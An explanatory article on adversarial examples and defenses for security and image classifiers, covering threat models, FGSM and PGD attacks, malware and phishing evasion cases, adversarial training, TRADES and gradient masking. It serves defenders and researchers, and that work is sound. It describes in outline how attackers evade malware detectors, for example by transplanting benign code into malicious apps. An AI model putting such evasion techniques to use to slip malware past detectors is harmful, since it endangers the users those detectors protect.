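# Adversarial training and input detectors for protecting AI classifiers from manipulation

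## How classifiers are manipulated and what a defender must specify first

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a malware detector sorts files into harmless and malicious, and an image classifier attaches a label such as "car" to a picture. Designers collect examples with known labels and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of those labels, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Trained classifiers are useful for security because they can judge files that no analyst has examined, which a list of known malware signatures cannot do. Such files are common. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of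 applications were unique to one machine.

Some of the people who supply a security classifier's inputs want it to fail. Malware authors modify their code to escape detection, and spammers misspell words. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its true label stays the same. Defenders have two main options: train the classifier on such inputs, which is called *adversarial training*, or add a *detector*, a component that flags or rejects manipulated inputs instead of letting the classifier label them. At best, each works only against attackers with particular aims, knowledge and means, so a defender has to specify these before building or buying a defense.

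### Scores, losses and gradients

Classifiers operate on numbers, so the first step is to turn each object into a list of numbers called features. For an image, these may be the brightness values of its pixels. For a PDF file, they may be how often each keyword occurs. The classifier combines the features into a score, using internal numbers called weights, and a threshold turns the score into a label. For example, a score above zero might mean the file is malicious.

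A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is on an input whose true label is known. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. A *gradient* lists, for each number that could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, and move the input in the direction of the gradient, which raises the loss.

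*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an adversarial example. Let M be the classifier, x the original input and δ the perturbation. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if it has the same true label as x, and M labels x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. The definition does not require δ to be small. Researchers usually add that requirement for images, because a change too faint to see cannot alter the true label. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the change there can be large, provided that the program still runs and still does its harm.

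### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier's score is the sum of each feature times its weight, plus a constant. For example, a classifier might have 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and flag files that score above zero as malicious. An attacker can lower the score by decreasing each feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and increasing each feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 5. A file that originally scored 4 would then score −1 and pass.

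Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that with n features, weights of average size m and a largest change of ε per feature, an attacker who chooses the sign of each change can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of features even if the largest single change stays the same. With 1,000 features that each contribute 0.005, the shift is 5. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. This is why a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

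A neural network is not linear, so an attacker uses the gradient at the current input in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. They tested it on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network on the full ten-digit task mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images.

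They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That conclusion has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its altered version lie on different pieces. The path between them also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models. For deep networks, it explains why the one-step attack is worth trying but not why it works as often as it does.

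### From spam filters to neural networks

An attacker who can reach the training data may corrupt a classifier before anyone uses it, which researchers call poisoning. An attacker who faces a finished classifier can only alter what goes into it, which they call *evasion*. Evasion is the subject here. (Security practitioners use the word more broadly, for any way of slipping past a detector, so a contract or a test plan should say which sense it intends.)

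Spammers practised evasion before researchers studied it. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers replaced predictable subject lines with distorted text that most people could still recognise but simple word filters missed. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), date the research field to 2004 and complain that many newcomers date it to 2014. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), the early papers by Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Two papers in 2013 extended evasion to more complex classifiers.

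*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013; online copy 2017), describes an attack that takes repeated small steps against the gradient of the classifier's score. Whenever the total change exceeds the permitted maximum, the attack moves the input back to the edge of what is allowed. A close relative of this procedure, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), later became the standard way to search for damaging alterations. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files with keyword counts as features. The attack could only add keywords, since removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF. A linear detector, set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, most often of the keyword "/Linearized", which is common in legitimate files. Neural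 networks at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were nearly flat far from the threshold and the search had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files, it succeeded far more often.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried on every network, and it was usually hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes found this way reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Examples made for one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models, and some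 worked even when the second model had been trained on entirely different images.

### Writing down the attacker

A threat model is a written description of the attacker. For evasion, it has to cover what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attackers usually want only one kind of error. A malware author wants malicious files to be classified as harmless and has little reason to make harmless files look malicious. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker who barely crosses the threshold is easy to stop, since the defender can move the threshold slightly. A defender should assume that a serious attacker is looking for an input that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

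Knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of model, its weights and the answers it returns. Three terms cover the usual cases:

- In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients directly.
- In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has only the model's answers to inputs of the attacker's choosing.
- In a *transfer* attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and reuses them on the real target.

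Keeping the weights secret may add little protection. In the PDF experiments, attackers who trained a substitute model on 100 files labeled by the target classifier succeeded only slightly less often than attackers with full knowledge of the target.

Vendors and researchers use terms such as "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that some "white-box" attackers had the training data and others did not. One paper's "gray-box" attacker, a label for partial knowledge, matched another's white-box attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and stating what the attacker knows and can read or write for every component of the system. The response to a query also matters. An attacker who sees a numerical score can tell whether each small change helped, but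 a bare label, or a blocklist entry that appears days later, reveals much less.

A *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make, by a stated measure. Work on images mostly uses two measures. The ℓ∞ (max-norm) budget limits the largest change to any single feature, so that max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change, so that √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε. In the linear example, moving all 1,000 features by 0.05 uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 × √1,000, about 1.58. The same ℓ2 budget would also allow a change of 1.58 to one feature and none to the rest, but the ℓ∞ budget would not. That change would be a poor choice for the attacker, as it moves the score by only 0.16. For files, a count of added keywords or bytes is often a more natural measure.

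Once the budget is set, two figures matter for a defence. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Robust accuracy is meaningless without the ε and the measure that define the budget. It is also an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget, because a better attack can only lower it.

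### Changing real objects

A budget on features limits how much an attacker can change a list of numbers, but someone who wants to infect a phone has to produce an app that installs and runs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of number lists the *feature space*. For images the two are nearly the same, since an attacker can set each pixel separately. For software they differ more. The Android malware detector DREBIN, for example, reduces an app to a long series of yes-or-no features that record which permissions, web addresses and components it contains. No formula turns a desired series back into a working app, and some series don't correspond to any working app.

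Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on any attack of this kind. First, the attacker can use only the available transformations. Adding code to a program is usually safe, but deleting it may break the program. Second, the altered object must keep its function. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the attacker runs tests. Third, the object must seem plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the alteration must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. One earlier attack on Android detectors failed to meet this fourth constraint because it added permissions that the app never used, which a defender can find and discard without any machine learning.

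Because of these constraints, an attacker who adds one function call must also add valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on, and each addition can switch on further features. The attacker cannot fully plan for these side-effect features, as Pierazzi and colleagues call them, and they may push the score either way. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the features exists within the limits that real objects impose. A classifier that withstood every permitted change to its features would therefore also withstand attacks that use real objects. But an attack that only alters feature lists does not show that any working malware could evade the classifier.

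Pierazzi and colleagues got malicious apps past DREBIN despite these constraints, which make attacks laborious to engineer. They cut pieces of code out of benign apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false when the app runs but that automated analysis struggles to resolve. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed, every modified malicious app evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version designed to make attackers change more features. Modifying an app took minutes on average. The result assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier.

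### How attackers evade deployed systems

All of this shows what a capable attacker could do. Apruzzese and colleagues, academics and staff from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, looked at what attackers do in practice and found little evidence that they use gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174, all linked to the 40 most imitated web domains, as too uncertain to decide. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The tricks were simple, and some pages combined several. Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left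 out the company name. The researchers concede that nobody can prove from a screenshot how its maker arrived at it. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it excludes any that fooled the detector with high confidence.

In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them all, and four teams succeeded. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days. A single contestant finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982, apparently with automation. A cap of 1,000 queries would have ruled out only the fourth team's method, so a query limit alone is weak protection against someone who knows web pages well. In a 2020 malware contest, the winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program and got all 50 samples past every detector. The detectors included the winning defence,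 which had a layer for spotting attackers who query repeatedly and stopped 77% of the malware submitted overall.

A deployed classifier is also usually one of several defences. At Facebook, a spammer must get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual patterns of activity before a content classifier matters, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check blocked them. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that finding an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature.

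Later work mostly agrees, but it adds less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented incidents and found that attackers repeatedly started by finding a channel that answers unlimited queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that some supposedly real-world cases were academic demonstrations that no malicious party would want to repeat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, still reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it takes that claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

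For most defenders, then, the first attacker to plan for is a domain expert who has no access to the model's gradients, makes a few hundred queries and does not mind visible changes. Cropping a logo changes many pixels by more than a small ℓ∞ budget allows, so high robust accuracy against faint pixel changes is almost no evidence that a classifier will catch the phishing pages above. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend weighing the attacker's likely gain against the cost of the attack, then combining the resulting likelihood with the possible damage, before deciding whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

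The white-box attacker still belongs in the test plan as a worst case. Attack tools are getting cheaper, attacks developed on substitute models can work on the real one, and an attacker without gradients can search in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's file-type classifier, notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. Buyers can use a distinction drawn by a reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, who considered it reasonable to claim that a defence holds against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that holds only because attackers have not learned what it is.

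### Making the classifier robust, or catching the input first

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. During training, a search such as PGD generates worst-case altered inputs within the budget, and the classifier learns to label them correctly. If this works, the classifier labels an altered malicious file as malicious without anyone having to detect the tampering. Because the budget determines which alterations the classifier trains on, a badly chosen budget hardens it against the wrong changes.

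A detector leaves the classifier unchanged. Its task sounds easier than classification because it only has to tell whether someone has manipulated the input, not what the input really is. The system can then reject a flagged input or send it to an analyst. A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of honest inputs that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because honest inputs vastly outnumber attacks in most systems. At 1%, a service that receives a million honest files a day would hold up 10,000 of them. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for an input that fools both it and the classifier. This is one form of *adaptive attack*, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

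## Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the most damaging version of each training example that the budget allows, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on the output of their own one-step attack in 2014, but most later work builds on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). That paper wrote the goal as a single formula and showed that a fairly simple search for damaging examples was good enough to train with.

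### The min-max objective

The formula is:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the classifier's weights, which the defender controls.
- x is an input and y its true label. E is the average over all such pairs, which in practice means the training set.
- δ is the perturbation, which the attacker controls.
- S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those within an ℓ∞ budget of ε.
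- L is the loss.

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation in S that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no perturbation in S fools the classifier on that input. This guarantee covers only perturbations in S, and it depends on finding the true maximum. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within S, so a search may stop at one that is not the highest.

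### The inner search: FGSM and PGD

In this notation, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In a neural network, the gradient at x may differ substantially from the gradient a short distance away, so a single large step can miss the worst input.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of its smaller steps:

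xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the budget, which for an ℓ∞ budget just means clipping each feature. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 8. The pixel may then range from 92 to 108. If the search starts at 105, uses steps of 2 and keeps finding that a brighter pixel raises the loss, the value goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the sign of the gradient changes. (The word "descent" is a leftover from optimisation theory. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

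PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Training passes over the same images many times, and the search starts from a new point on each pass, so the network trains on a variety of perturbations. FGSM without a random start produces a much narrower set, and a network can learn to handle only those perturbations.

To test whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is experimental and covers only particular networks. The pattern can break when a network's gradients become uninformative, as in some of the failures below.

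### The outer step

Once the search has produced an altered batch, training proceeds as usual, with the altered inputs in place of the originals:

```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to [−ε, ε] and x + δ to the valid range
    θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ)
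```

K is the number of attack steps and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The labels stay the same throughout.

The last line treats δ as a constant, although the best attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Its assumptions don't hold in practice, because real networks contain kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the rule anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

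### One update by hand

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct answer. In this example, the weights are w = (2, −1) with no constant term, the input x = (1, 1) has label +1, and an attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.5. The clean margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

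As in the earlier linear example, the attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the worst permitted input is (0.5, 1.5), with a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5. For any linear classifier, the worst-case margin is the clean margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

A training step on this loss adds η × s × label × input to the weights, where s = 1/(1 + e^m) is larger when the classifier does worse. On the worst-case input s is 0.622, and on the clean input it is 0.269. With a learning rate of 1, the two possible steps give:

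| | Before | After a step on the clean input | After a step on the worst-case input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.269, −0.731) | (2.311, −0.066) |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3 | 3 | 2.378 |
| Clean margin | 1 | 1.538 | 2.245 |
| Worst-case margin | −0.5 | 0.038 | 1.056 |

The larger s explains some of the difference, but even with s = 0.622, a step in the clean direction would raise the worst-case margin only to 0.745. The clean step increases one weight and shrinks the other by the same amount, so the attacker can still reduce the margin by as much as before. The step on the worst-case input nearly removes the second weight, which helped the attacker most relative to its contribution to the clean margin.

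### Budget and search settings

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may therefore change by up to 8. The usual budget for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, is 4/255. These budgets are conventions, useful mainly for making papers comparable. A defender with a real threat model should base the budget on that threat model instead.

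If the training budget is too small, attacks slightly larger than it can still fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget passed 0.3. A budget that is too large makes the task impossible, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on that scale can turn every image the same grey. Small networks may fail to learn at much smaller budgets. Some that learned the ordinary task without trouble assigned the same label to every image when trained against PGD.

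The number of steps K and the step size α must together be large enough for the search to cross the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 for a budget of 8, enough to reach either edge from most starting points. The settings have changed little since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of ε/4, again 2 units, over 100 passes through the training data. Each extra step adds training time because it needs another run forwards and backwards through the network.

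Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tested how much the extra steps improve robustness. They trained the same medium-sized network, ResNet-18, with PGD and with over twenty methods that need less computation, all without extra data. They scored the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs.

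On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 44.33%. Weight averaging, which means deploying a running average of the weights instead of the final weights, raised PGD training to 50.49% with little extra computation, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. The best one-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, reached 50.10% robust accuracy. One-step training can therefore nearly match PGD training with weight averaging, provided that something else stabilises it.

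### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective trains only on altered inputs and gives no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors an attacker can cause into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. For more than two classes, the usual form is:

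min over θ of E [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The function f gives the classifier's predicted probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which measures the error on the clean input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities on the altered input differ from those on the clean one. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term rewards consistent predictions even when they are wrong.

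The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the clean loss and the consistency term. In the logistic example, the clean loss before the update is 0.313. The attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.73 to 0.38, which gives a consistency (KL) term of 0.257. At β = 1 the consistency term makes up 45% of the total loss, and at β = 6 it makes up 83%.

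Zhang and colleagues show the two extremes with an artificial task. Inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker cannot increase its error. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows without limit. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but real images are not striped like this, so it does not show how large the conflict is for photographs.

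In practice, β needs tuning for each model. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried values from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% as β rose. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so values above 3 lowered both. The paper cites earlier work that found 5 to be best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that dominate this field.

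### More data and larger models

The largest gains since 2019 have come with extra training images, most of them synthetic. Researchers train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and add millions of its images to the training set. Wu and colleagues measured the effect while holding the network and the number of training passes fixed. With only real CIFAR-10 images, their model reached 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images from a pool of 50 million made up 90% of the mix, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and accuracy under attack to 73.77%. With generated images alone, accuracy under attack was almost as high, at 73.56%.

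These gains suggest that much of what looked like a limit of adversarial training was a shortage of data. Pan and Yao caution that a very large synthetic set can make it harder to separate training data from test data and make robustness estimates too optimistic. Their concern applies to most top leaderboard entries. The obstacle is more basic for a malware classifier, because a generator would have to produce working programs with reliable labels.

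Larger networks also help, because keeping every point within ε of a training example on the correct side of the decision boundary requires a more complicated boundary than separating the examples themselves. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, moving from a base-size to a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Tripling the base-size model's training time raised it slightly more, to 72.52%. The large model trained with five times the original number of passes over the data reached 74.97%.

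The best settings also depend on the type of network. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard rule for updating weights, and 94.35% with a newer rule called Lion. A WideResNet did about equally well with either. Someone who copies a recipe to a different architecture may therefore blame adversarial training for a failure caused by the update rule. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) combined a very large transformer with a web-scale dataset and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 percentage points.

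### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can collapse without any sign in the training logs. *SORA* (2026) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD falls to about zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to FGSM rises quickly.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse closely in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the fall happened within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. By then the FGSM perturbations no longer did damage, so the network was effectively training on clean images. Under a weaker three-step PGD attack, measured robust accuracy misleadingly rose to 86%.

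Training does not correct the collapse because the loss barely changes, which leaves gradient descent almost no slope to push the weights back. Pan measured training loss and PGD robustness along a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the network has learned to treat the attack's own pattern as a trigger, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to a hidden mark. Both accounts may be right, since Pan describes how the weights move and the backdoor account describes what the network has learned afterwards.

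Several remedies work in at least some settings. FGSM can start from a random point, or from noise larger than the budget. A penalty can keep the gradients at neighbouring points aligned. Pan's remedy checks ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops. The method Pan built it on collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it, and robust accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Whatever the remedy, anyone who trains with one-step attacks should run PGD with at least ten steps on held-out data after every epoch, because the collapse does not show up in clean accuracy or in accuracy against the training attack.

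### Robust overfitting

PGD training can overfit gradually. Extra epochs often do little harm to test accuracy in ordinary training, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then declines, even as the network keeps improving on the altered training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy jumped after the cut at epoch 100 and dropped in later epochs.

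The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images, attack them with ten-step PGD during training and keep the weights that score highest on them. Weight averaging also helps, as do softer labels, which give the correct category slightly less than full probability. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work that traces part of the problem to full-probability labels. More data can make early stopping unnecessary. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images and kept the final checkpoint.

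*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* changes the attacker's objective. In standard training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, although the attacker's real goal is a wrong label. When the attack searches directly for misclassification, the late decline disappears in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. Few results on the main leaderboard use this approach, so its advantage at larger scale is less certain.

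### Masked gradients and the TRADES finding

A network can resist PGD because few adversarial examples exist, or because its gradients no longer lead to them. In the second case, called gradient masking, the loss surface around an input may be almost flat, or so jagged that small steps along the gradient don't reach an adversarial example. The measured robust accuracy is then too high, and an attacker who uses another search method finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.

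Researchers had known for years that this could happen with unusual defences. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, a paper published at a conference in 2025, found it in one of the most trusted methods. They trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 categories, and changed only the random seed:

| | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
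|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A team that picked the better model by clean accuracy and PGD would have chosen the masked run, which was only half as robust. The problem showed up under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Such an attack has less information than PGD, so it should normally do less damage, and if it does far more, the model's gradients are misleading.

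The settings strongly affect the risk. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination and counted those whose PGD accuracy exceeded their Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. At a learning rate of 0.1, the counts out of ten were:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought the count from ten to zero. The problem was also more common with 100 categories than with ten. So a low β helps preserve clean accuracy but carries a risk that depends on the other training settings. Wu and colleagues preferred a β of 3, but they used batches of 1,024, a much lower learning rate and a different optimiser. They also scored their main models with AutoAttack, which would have exposed this kind of masking.

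Li and colleagues trace the fault to the consistency term. Training can shrink the gap between clean and altered outputs by making the classifier stable, or by shaping the loss surface so that the training attack fails to open the gap. They found two warning signs that appear during training. One is accuracy on altered training images that rises above accuracy on clean ones, which makes no sense if the attack is working. The other is a jump in a quantity called the first-order stationary condition:

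FOSC = max over δ ∈ S of (x + δ − xₖ) · ∇ₓ L(xₖ)

It uses the slope at the attack's last point, xₖ, to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the search moved to the best remaining point within the budget. A value near zero means the search has finished, while a large value means it got stuck. Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training inputs whenever the value passes a threshold. Some runs recovered on their own, but that isn't something to count on.

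Weak attacks can overstate a model's robustness even without outright masking. Gonçalves and colleagues' ordinary PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Their proposed module, which rescales the network's internal signals, raised the 20-step PGD score by 9.5 points but the AutoAttack score by only 3.0, which is the better estimate of the module's benefit.

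### Where the image results stand

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard to separate real progress from inflated claims. It scores every model with AutoAttack and records a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. It accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust.

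The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show how far adversarial training has come. Except for the last row, the figures are from RobustBench, and robust accuracy is the lowest value known:

| Model | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
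| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse (2024) | 300 million synthetic images | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Large vision transformer, Wu and colleagues (2025) | 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% (AutoAttack only) |

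The early methods have held up reasonably well. Mądry and colleagues originally reported a robust accuracy of 45.8%, and TRADES originally reported about 57%. Four other published defences on the list have robust accuracies below 2%.

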